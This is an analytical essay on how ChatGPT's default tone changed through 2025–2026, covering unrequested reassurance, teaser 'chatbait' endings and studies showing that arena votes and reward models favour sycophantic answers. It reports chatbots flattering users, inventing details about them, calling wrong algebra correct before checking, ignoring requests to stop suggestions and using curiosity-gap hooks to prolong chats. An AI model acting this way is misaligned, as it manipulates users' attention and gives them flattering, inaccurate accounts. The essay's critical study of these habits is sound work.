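ChatGPT's tone had already changed once in 2025. In April, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025). GPT-5 followed in August, and The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) called its tone frostier. People complained about that too, and some said they were "losing a friend overnight".

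OpenAI then made the default warmer again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* and its product announcements give this sequence:

| Date | Change | How OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | "warmer by default and more conversational" |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Keeps GPT-5.1's warmer, more conversational tone |
| 19 December 2025 | New settings | Users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists |
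| 22 January 2026 | New personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February 2026 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer "unnecessary proclamations" |

The January change was to the system prompt. The February update came 19 days later and applied to both the app and the developer interface. It seems intended to have the opposite effect, although a reply can be both conversational and measured.

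OpenAI illustrated GPT-5.1's warmer tone with almost the same phrase that it later set out to reduce. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), a user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5.1 Thinking's answer ends, "Take a breath. You're good." Less than four months later, OpenAI gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of phrasing that GPT-5.3 would use less often.

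Reassurance suited the coffee question because the user was upset and had asked for it. GPT-5's older answer was also sympathetic, calling the spill "such a gut-punch feeling". But GPT-5.1 also praised the user for staying in the meeting, which the user had never mentioned. A model invented the same kind of detail when it added to a student's essay that a car crash had "haunted" the writer.

### Why can't I find love in San Francisco?

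To show what had changed in March, OpenAI published two answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". Most of GPT-5.2's answer is about the city: more men than women in some age groups, long working hours, people who expect to move away, and too much choice on dating apps. It also includes several emotional remarks, most of which have a counterpart in GPT-5.3's answer.

| GPT-5.2's wording | What it assumes about the user | Closest wording from GPT-5.3 |
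|---|---|---|
| "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | They fear that they are defective and that nobody else has this problem | "not usually because there's something wrong with them" |
| "Even high-achieving, attractive, socially skilled people struggle here" | They will feel better in impressive company | "Ironically, it's harder for high-quality people" |
| "None of those mean you're unlovable" | They will take advice as proof that nobody could love them | "Not a personal failure" |
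| "The Brutally Honest Question" | They have been avoiding a hard truth | "Honest answer" |
| "surrounded by people who aren't wired for the kind of love you want" | They want a deeper love than the people around them do | "You might not be the problem" |

ChatGPT inserts an attention-grabbing heading that introduces a "brutally honest" question, but the question offers more comfort. It asks whether the user really can't find love or is just among people who aren't suited to it, and the second option is a compliment.

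Just before the line about being unlovable, GPT-5.2 suggests that the user may keep attracting emotionally unavailable people or be dating in too narrow a circle. The line is meant to repair any damage those suggestions may have done. Most people wouldn't conclude from either suggestion that they were unlovable, but the reassurance introduces that idea.

GPT-5.3 still opens with the reassurance that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, including smart and attractive ones, and that the cause usually isn't something wrong with them. OpenAI nevertheless says that the model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful line about not being broken. The new opening is better because it is about people in general, which lets the user decide whether it applies, and because it leaves out the words "broken" and "unlovable".

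GPT-5.3 was more flattering in another respect. GPT-5.2's answer included four explanations that involved the user's own habits or wishes, such as relying on apps instead of meeting people through shared interests. GPT-5.3's answer had nine numbered points, nearly all about the city, its other residents or the user's good qualities. These include the claims that thoughtful and emotionally deep people have a harder time there and that many people find love after leaving. A user whose problem was a narrow social circle would have learned more from GPT-5.2's answer.

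GPT-5.3 also tells the user, "You're actually moving to New York soon", and describes how they talk about relationships, although the question mentions neither. It may have taken these details from earlier chats or made them up. If both models could see earlier chats, the user might already have told ChatGPT about feeling like a failure, which would make "you're not broken" less presumptuous than it looks. Similarly, in the GPT-5.1 announcement, GPT-5.1 Instant answers a request for relaxation tips by calling the user Ron and referring to "everything you've got going on lately", but nothing on the page shows what that was.

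### What a denial implies

"You're not broken" is friendly and may well be true, but people rarely deny something unless somebody might believe it. An employee whose manager opens a meeting with "Nobody thinks you're incompetent" will wonder who suggested they were. The San Francisco question didn't mention being broken, so the user has to guess why the model did. They may have sounded damaged, or the model may treat being single as a sign of damage.

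"Take a breath" has a similar effect, because it implies that the reader is agitated. It is also hard to answer, since an annoyed denial looks like agitation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*, a user who had become upset with the software while arguing with GPT-5.2 about its memory feature wrote, "I am NOT PANICKING."

According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, Reddit users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking although they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. Hall notes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes. Repetition probably made the replies more irritating, because users could see that the same comforting line went to everyone and wasn't a response to them.

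Some users who object to this reassurance don't mind warmth itself. In another forum thread, *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User’s Voice*, one participant wanted the model to stay friendly and even casual, but "not describing me or my experience for me". A model's reply can be warm or joking without stating how the user feels. GPT-5.1 did state it when it told the coffee spiller, "You're rattled".

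### When the distress is real

Someone who asks why they can't find love may well be lonely, and a friend would probably hear some sadness in the question even though it's unstated. People in serious trouble don't always say so, and a model that reassured only users who said they were distressed would fail some of them.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to detect potential signs of distress more accurately and to respond in language that feels "supportive and grounding". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that responses falling short of its desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. This training could have contributed to the later complaints, since a model trained to look for distress may also detect it in users who aren't distressed. That is only a guess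 based on the timing, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3 doesn't give it as the cause.

A developer could have good reasons to accept many unwanted comforting replies. Let p be the chance that a user is distressed, B the harm of giving a distressed person no comfort, and C the harm of comforting somebody who is fine. Comforting does less harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

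p > C / (B + C)

If failing to comfort a distressed person is nine times as bad as annoying a contented one, comforting everybody becomes the best policy once more than 10% of people are distressed. Just above that threshold, almost nine out of ten people would get comfort they didn't need.

But a model can offer comfort without assuming the user needs it. It could explain why dating in San Francisco is difficult and then add, "If this has been getting you down, we can talk about that too." A lonely user can accept the offer. For other users, it takes only a few seconds to read and doesn't tell them how they feel.

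Some users value the warmth. The Star quotes one who said an earlier version of ChatGPT had helped them through some of the darkest periods of their life, with a "warmth and understanding that felt human". In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a forum thread about keeping the warmer model, one participant complained of the newer models' "stiff and uninspired tone". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) says users are strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebel when it changes.

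A writer in Prospect was calmed by a warm, validating reply from ChatGPT and turned to it "again and again" over the following weeks. One evening the writer asked, "Why am I struggling with low mood?" and ChatGPT said it was really sorry they felt that way, in a conversation that lasted an hour. Unlike the similarly worded question about San Francisco, this one mentions the writer's mood, so ChatGPT didn't have to assume it. The writer knew it was unwise to seek help from an unregulated service with an incentive to keep people online. This concern differs from the complaint about condescension, because even appropriate comfort can encourage a bad habit.

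### Two retiring mailmen

OpenAI's other comparison of emotional writing is between two poems. The prompt asked for a short one with an emotional impact about a Philadelphia mailman's last round before he retires. Because the user requested emotion, neither counts as sentimental framing, but they evoke feeling in different ways.

GPT-5.2 introduces its poem by promising "a quiet emotional punch". It gives feelings to the whole neighbourhood, where the stoops remember the man's footsteps and people wave as if practising a goodbye they never wanted to say. At the last door his hands tremble, "not from age" but from "the tenderness of leaving". GPT-5.2 names the emotion and rules out another explanation for the trembling. As in the San Francisco answer, it could have left the feeling to the other person.

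GPT-5.3 relies more on objects. It describes a stoop with a chipped blue rail and the mail the man has carried for forty years, including court summonses and postcards of beaches he never saw. When a woman tells him he'll be missed, he nods and keeps walking, and the reader has to work out what he feels.

OpenAI says the older poem leans "slightly more on sentiment and abstraction", which is fair. Its claim that the new ending doesn't explain the emotion is less convincing, because the lid of the last mailbox closes with a sound "like something gentle ending" and a mailbox emoji follows the final word. The poems also share much of their material, including leaning streets or houses, familiar stoops and the man's hands at the final stop.

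### One answer from each model

OpenAI chose these examples to promote a new product and showed one answer per model. A chat model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single pair is weak evidence of how often either model reassures people. Suppose the old and new models each add unrequested comfort to 30% of their answers. For any one question, the chance that the old model adds it and the new one doesn't is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. A company that tried ten questions would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.79¹⁰) of finding at least one such pair.

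The GPT-5.3 announcement reports that, on questions in areas such as medicine and law, the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without. It gives no figure for tone, and OpenAI says that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". But researchers could measure unrequested reassurance by collecting questions that express no distress, having people mark every answer that comforts the user, and comparing the rates for the old model, the new model and human advisers.

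It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.2 wrote the San Francisco answer. If it was the version from after 10 February, the "more measured" update had not stopped the unrequested reassurance. OpenAI took GPT-5.2 out of ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, so users can no longer repeat the comparison there.

The complaints can't show how common the habit was either, because satisfied users rarely post about tone. By August 2026, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, so a thousand complaints would represent one in a million of them. Even a large protest may be mainly about something other than tone. OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit about the warmer GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical, but according to The Decoder the frustration centred on safety controls. The complaints are still good evidence that the habit existed and bothered people, especially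 since OpenAI accepted the criticism.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI mostly promised tidier answers in later updates. On 16 March, it adjusted GPT-5.3's follow-up tone and teaser endings. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promises tighter answers and fewer "gratuitous emojis" while "keeping the warmth and personality". Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes in tone can provoke a backlash. Later updates in May and June aimed for more natural conversation and more "tasteful" responses.

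None of the examples in the GPT-5.5 announcement tests for unrequested comfort, but in one, both models reassure a user too early. The user uploads some algebra and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.3 calls the work "clean and correct", GPT-5.5 says "this is correct" and suggests a "tiny improvement", and both then find that the solution is wrong. GPT-5.5 goes on to find the mistake and solve the equation, which is why OpenAI prefers its answer. The user asked for a verdict, but both models praised the work before checking it. This may be a mathematical error more than a habit of tone.

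Some users still found the new default patronising. In *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a user objected to forced "kindness" and phrases like "I understand why you think that way", and also called the tone corporate and robotic.

OpenAI's latest detailed statement about the default tone is *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026). According to OpenAI, the updated model for paying users gives more focused answers and offers a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". It should also keep the same tone whether it answers quickly or reasons for longer. In the main example, a question about cycling to the beach without getting wet, GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is shorter than GPT-5.5's, but the question gave neither model much reason to offer reassurance.

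GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reached ordinary chats in October, Sol for most paying users and Luna for free users and those on the cheapest plan. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes interactive elements and answers that start sooner, but doesn't mention emotional tone. Two weeks later, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) still told readers how to tone ChatGPT down. Komando says most people have never opened the settings that control how ChatGPT talks to them. If so, most people get OpenAI's default tone.

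## Teaser endings in ChatGPT

In March 2026, just after OpenAI had set out to reduce ChatGPT's unrequested reassurance, users began complaining about how its answers ended. One user had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy, layered hairstyle. According to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, the answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" that can ruin the result, "especially for your hair type". It added emojis of eyes and scissors but didn't say what the mistake was.

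The line creates a curiosity gap, the distance between what readers know and what they have just learned they could know. Readers learn that a mistake can ruin their hair, which makes the information seem valuable, but the line leaves out what the mistake is. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) draws on George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory, which holds that a gap in people's knowledge attracts their attention and motivates them to look for the missing piece.

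A plain offer of further help would be "I can also list some common mistakes with wolf cuts." It also invites another message, but the user knows what they would get and can decide whether they need it. With the teaser, the user has to ask for the information to find out whether it is worth having.

Clickbait headlines use the same trick, but they lead to an article that already exists. A chat model writes its answer from start to finish, so it can announce a mistake before it has written what the mistake is. If the user asks, the model then has to produce something dramatic enough to fit the announcement. MediaCat reports that some users said the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never shared it.

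### "Chatbait" before March

Complaints about ChatGPT's endings were already common in 2025. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises Lila Shroff's September article in The Atlantic about an experiment with "chatbait". ChatGPT kept offering Shroff new headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. It also offered other users playlist links that it couldn't provide. Gemini and Claude were less pushy and mostly gave straightforward answers.

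The word "chatbait" covers more than teasers. Newser applies it to "Want a 1-minute migraine hack?", which is a teaser by the definition above, but also to offers of quizzes and to Instagram bots that send people messages such as "Miss me?" Earlier that year, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom complained more broadly that every answer ended with "another little question". A claim that chatbait is increasing could therefore refer to several different behaviors, some of them harmless.

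### The baseball answer

On 3 March, four days before the Reddit thread about wolf cuts, OpenAI published a mild example of a teaser ending in its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant. The announcement compares two answers to a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason and why it matters for the sport's long-term outlook. GPT-5.2 named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dates from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 named Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million deal with the Los Angeles Dodgers, and OpenAI presents this answer as the better one.

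Both answers end with a sentence that begins "If you want, I can also". GPT-5.2 offers to discuss whether the Soto deal improves competitive balance "or quietly undermines it", which is a little dramatic but makes clear what the user would get. GPT-5.3 offers to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected" and calls this "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase", without explaining what it signals. The user had asked about baseball's longer-term outlook, so that explanation belonged in the answer.

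OpenAI chose this pair to show better use of web search, which may be why nobody removed the ending. But the habit evidently continued after the tone correction that OpenAI announced on the same page. Three of GPT-5.3's four answers there, all but the poem about the mailman, end by inviting another message. In an answer about long-distance archery, the invitation is justified because the model needs the distance and the type of bow. The answer about finding love in San Francisco is closer to a teaser, because it ends with a question for anyone who wants "a sharper take", which makes the nine points above it seem less sharp than they could have been.

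On 16 March, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". The release note gives three examples: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Many plain offers begin with "If you want", so OpenAI's category seems wider than teasers in the strict sense. The note includes no figures or explanation of what caused the phrasing.

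### Where the teasers came from

The best evidence on the cause is *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post by a researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The author asked GPT-5-series models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. In 450 runs without a system prompt, no answer contained one. The author then sent randomly selected everyday requests to eight models, again without a system prompt, and found no teasers in 864 answers.

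Zero teasers in a sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model adds a teaser with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a rough upper limit for each model:

| Model | Answers | Teasers | Upper limit for teasers | Plain offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 0 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 0 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
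| GPT-5.3 | 126 | 0 | 2.4% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 0 | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 0 | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0 | 1.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0 | 1.5% | 70.6% |

The limits are loose for the larger Claude models but fairly tight for OpenAI's. The limit for the yard question is 0.7%. GPT-5-mini labelled the answers and flagged three as bait, but the author read those three and rejected the labels. A stricter reader might have kept them, and might also count OpenAI's baseball ending as a teaser, which the author would consider an offer.

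The author also points to the timing. Posts on Twitter, which the author calls speculative evidence, suggest that the teasers appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time. They still appeared in response to the yard question on 16 March but were gone on 17 March. A change to the system prompt could affect several models at once and would be quick to reverse, whereas behavior learned in training would more likely appear with a new model.

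I think the system prompt is the most plausible explanation for the March surge, but this isn't proven. A direct test would give the same models ChatGPT's system prompt and check whether the teasers came back. The zeros would also be weaker evidence if the author ran the models after OpenAI's update, which may have changed the developer version too. And chatbait already existed by September 2025, so a prompt change in March can't fully explain it unless earlier prompts had a similar effect.

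The prompt may also only have triggered a habit that the models picked up in training, a possibility the author allows for. Preference training could have produced such a habit if raters liked answers that promised more, but there is no direct evidence that they did. A trained habit is a better explanation for plain offers, which appeared without any system prompt in 6% of one model's answers and 71% of another's. That difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models.

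The wording could be imitated from web copy. "You'll never believe" is a stock clickbait phrase, and pretraining data contains a great deal of clickbait. But exposure to clickbait probably isn't enough to cause teasers, since all eight models in the table were presumably trained on it too and none of them produced one. A system prompt that asked for an engaging next step might lead a model to use the phrases that websites use for the same purpose, though this is a guess, as is any account of what the prompt contained.

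### Did OpenAI want longer conversations?

MediaCat states as fact that these endings are meant to increase engagement, and its evidence is that OpenAI has a reason to want this. It cites the analyst Benedict Evans for the figure that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and argues that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. OpenAI shows ads to people on its free and cheapest plans in several countries.

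Even a small effect could matter to such a business. If users send another message with probability q after every answer, the average conversation contains 1/(1 − q) answers. A teaser that raised q from 0.6 to 0.7 would lengthen the average conversation from 2.5 answers to 3.3, an increase of a third. However, each extra answer costs money to produce, and users on a flat monthly subscription pay nothing extra for it.

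An incentive to use teasers doesn't show that OpenAI planned them. According to Newser, OpenAI told The Atlantic's readers that its goal is helpfulness. It didn't respond to MediaCat, which suggests that the system may have begun to favour teasers without anybody planning it, because they got more follow-up questions during testing. MediaCat also notes that the complaints coincided with the release of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI promoted as good at longer tasks. But OpenAI's correction was to GPT-5.3 Instant, so GPT-5.4's training is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI also acted within ten days of the Reddit thread, which is evidence against a deliberate and valued strategy, although a company may drop a strategy once it becomes embarrassing.

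### Counting hooks across models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison than the blog post's, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Among other things, it measured "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36.3% of the relevant cases, which seems at first to contradict the blog post, where the same model produced no teasers. Neither test used a system prompt.

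The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues count cliffhangers, but also reminders that the chatbot is always available and more warmth than the request called for. They also included a message in the count for hooks only if ChatGPT or one of three other older models had already answered it with one. The 36.3% is therefore a rate for messages likely to draw hooks, many of them personal or chatty, and is little evidence of how often Claude would end with a teaser when somebody asks about raking a yard.

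Hooks are also hard for models to judge consistently. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found them in 49.3% of all the models' responses, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same responses. In a small check, two people agreed on 19 of 20 cases. Claude matched the human labels 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched them 57.5% of the time. Rewording a user's message without changing its meaning altered the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other behaviour in the study. A ranking of models on hooks alone would therefore be unreliable.

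Huang and colleagues collected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations but a later one did. Of the 273 violations they confirmed in these conversations, 126 were hooks, by far the largest group. The blog post checked only single answers, so it would have missed teaser endings that appear later in a conversation, like the ever-quicker headache remedies.

### Do such endings keep people talking?

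Borah and colleagues come closest to testing what users want at the end of an answer, although they studied questions rather than teasers. They showed 50 people a user's message with three responses: a direct answer, a practical question (such as whether to continue), and a question meant to provoke thought. People most often preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the thought-provoking question as the one that would make them want to keep exploring the topic.

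So people may prefer one response but be more likely to continue after another. A company that judged endings by whether users replied could end up favouring those that users like less. The effect on replies also varied between two sets of real conversations. In one, users were slightly more likely to ask something after a thought-provoking question than after another kind of question, while in the other they were less likely to.

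Chat logs can also mislead researchers about what keeps people talking. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. But someone who flirts with a chatbot probably planned to stay for a while anyway. Counting replies after teasers would have the same problem if ChatGPT used teasers more often on topics that people enjoy. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly adding a teaser, a plain offer or nothing to the end of the same answer, then recording who replied and whether they were glad they had.

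### Follow-ups since March

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default from May, "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". This differs from the March promise because a model could ask fewer questions and still use teasers just as often. The wolf-cut teaser, for example, contained no question.

Some users still complain about endings, but mostly about unwanted suggestions. In *Serious Report*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a high school teacher objected that a large share of GPT-5.6's responses ended with two or three possible next steps. The teacher already had a plan for each lesson, and the suggestions pulled the conversation away from it. ChatGPT ended its reply with another suggestion when the teacher asked how to turn them off, and repeated instructions to stop had no reliable effect.

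This one person's account doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was worse than earlier models. The teacher had the same trouble with GPT-5.5, and another participant blamed a switch to GPT-5.5 for similar behaviour. The suggestions were plain offers that specified the next step. The "Explore further" options that the teacher also saw beneath summaries of ChatGPT's saved memories may be a feature of the app rather than part of the model's answers.

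## How human votes and reward models favour emotional answers

Users complain about ChatGPT's reassurance and teaser endings, even though companies train chat models towards answers that people rate highly. This may be because a tone that irritates people after months of use still wins when they compare two answers once. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, offers a way to check whether it wins such comparisons. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names.

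*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 blog post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues for LMArena, which runs the site, investigated whether emotional answers win more of these votes. The team had Gemini 2.0 Flash give the model's side of each conversation one of five labels, from very positive ("Extremely enthusiastic, excited") through neutral ("Calm, factual") to very negative, which covers anger and sarcasm. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so a calm account of a massacre should count as neutral.

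The post's example of a very positive answer responds to a question about which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model calls the question "very specific and delightful", names James Dean, adds six emojis and signs off with "Happy fact-hunting!" (William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk, seems a likelier owner.)

The table shows how often answers with the tone on the left beat answers with the tone at the top, in percent:

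| Tone | Very positive | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | – | 55.0 | 63.7 | 78.3 | 57.0 |
| Positive | 45.0 | – | 58.6 | 70.7 | 59.7 |
| Neutral | 36.3 | 41.4 | – | 63.9 | 46.0 |
| Negative | 21.7 | 29.3 | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| Very negative | 43.0 | 40.3 | 54.0 | 64.8 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time. The Arena ranks models on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a win rate of p corresponds to a gap of

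400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points. For 63.7%, that is about 98 points.

### What remains after controls

The 98 points can't all be credited to tone. If the best models of early 2025 also happened to be cheerful, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone at all. Chen and colleagues therefore extended a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which estimates the strength of each model and the effect of style together:

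log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σₖ γₖzₖ

Here zₖ is the difference between the two answers on style feature k, and γₖ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The method divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a bigger difference than 520 against 500. It then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation.

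Chen and colleagues ran the regression with all the style features, and again without length and formatting:

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
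| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

The equation in *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment that rated models with the same method, shows how to convert these coefficients to Elo points per standard deviation. Multiplying each one by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, gives about 41 points for length and about 5 for a very positive tone.

The 5 points aren't directly comparable with the 98, because one standard deviation isn't the same as a switch from neutral to very positive. If Chen and colleagues scaled the labels like the other features, the raw difference for a label is 1 when only answer A has it, −1 when only answer B has it, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of all answers has the label and the two answers' tones are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is √(2p(1 − p)).

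The post doesn't give these shares, so the next step needs invented ones. Suppose 10% of answers are very positive and 40% are neutral. The standard deviations are then 0.42 and 0.69, and a very positive answer has an advantage over a neutral one of

0.0285 / 0.42 + 0.0258 / 0.69 ≈ 0.10

in log-odds. This is about 18 Elo points, or a win rate of 52.6%. With the coefficients for tone and emojis only, the advantage is about 29 points. So under these assumptions, most of the original 98 points disappear once the regression accounts for which models wrote the answers, and length and formatting explain some of the rest.

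The 18-point advantage could be an underestimate. Two answers to the same question probably have similar tones, which would make differences rarer and the standard deviations smaller. A correlation of 0.5 between their tones would raise the advantage to about 26 points. Enthusiasm also makes answers longer, as the James Dean answer shows, so controlling for length may remove part of the effect of tone.

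Controlling for tone and the other style features lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the ranking of Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style. This doesn't prove that Claude's answers were more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers in ways the regression can't detect.

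Some of the apparent effect of emojis on votes can come from other features that appear with them. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. An increase of one standard deviation in emojis raised the odds of winning by 8.8% when they examined emojis alone, but by 3.5% when they also included bold text, headers, lists and code. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from emojis. The French study didn't measure tone, so part of its emoji effect may come from cheerful wording around the emojis. The two studies also scale emoji counts differently, so their effect sizes are hard to compare.

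LMArena's leaderboard has controlled for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. But the version of style control in *RSI Arena* covers only length, headers, lists and bold text, so a model could still gain points there for a cheerful tone.

### Why very negative answers sometimes win

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54.0% of the time and beat negative ones 64.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A polite compliment doesn't do what the user asked, so the harsher answer deserves to win.

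LMArena's example of a very negative answer points to another explanation. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is rude but correct, while a friendlier reply that invented a date would be wrong.

The example of a merely negative answer contains a fussy remark that the user didn't need to say Sally is a girl, and it concludes that she has seven sisters when she has one. Voters could reject such an answer for the mistake alone. The negative label may also include many refusals, which would lose votes because they don't help.

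These differences in win rate may be largely due to chance. The reported win rate of very negative answers against positive ones, 0.402597, equals 31/77 to six decimal places, so it may be based on only 77 votes. Even with 500 votes, chance could easily produce a 54% win rate if voters were evenly split.

### What reward models score highly

People can't judge every answer that a chat model writes during training, so a reward model scores most of them. If the reward model has learned to score emotional answers higher, the chat model will learn to write more emotionally. AI companies rarely release the reward models behind their chatbots, so researchers mostly study open ones, which may behave differently.

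*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's top answers included "love", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". Its lowest-scoring answers included slurs, "massacres" and, oddly, "pathologist", which scored about the same as "killers".

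"Love" is a sensible answer to that question, so its high score isn't evidence of a bias towards sentimental writing. The reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but the pattern reversed when the researchers used a negative prompt. The models were therefore responding to what the question asked for. Their scores also differed a lot, even when they came from the same developer.

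*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested warmth more directly and found the opposite preference. The study had GPT-4o write answers to questions about values, such as whether family is important, and then rewrite each answer in different styles. Two reward models and four chat models acting as judges then compared pairs of answers that took the same position, one worded warmly and the other coldly. Without information about the user's taste, they tended to favour the colder, more formal wording.

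Ghate and colleagues suggest that the models' judgments still mainly reflect the professional register of instruction-tuning text. The questions may also matter, since a formal tone arguably suits an essay-like answer about religion or immigration but not an answer to somebody who has just lost a job. All the conversations were also synthetic and came from only 24 combinations of a prompt and a value statement. Still, the result counts against the idea that reward models score warm answers higher whatever the question.

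The evidence is stronger for flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. In one example, a plain statement that exercise has health benefits became "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" followed by praise for the user's "insightful question".

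People chose the sycophantic answers about half the time, while three chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them about 75–85% of the time. A developer who used such a judge instead of human raters could therefore train a model to flatter people more than they want.

The four trained reward models in the same study didn't favour sycophancy more often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. A coin flip would disagree on about 50%, so the reward models had learned little about when people prefer sycophantic answers.

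Averaged over all five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' choices, but the models tended to favour these features, while people slightly disfavoured them. None of the five is emotion as such, so the figures don't measure how much reward models favour emotional text.

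A reward model can exaggerate a small imbalance in its training data, as the results for jargon show. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on this data favoured jargon so often that they disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs. A slight preference for a warm tone could grow in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

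Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that sycophancy bias persisted in five newer reward models, most of them close to the best available. The models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. If a reward model favours the style of one cheerful chatbot, other companies' models trained with it could pick up that tone even if no rater asked for cheerfulness.

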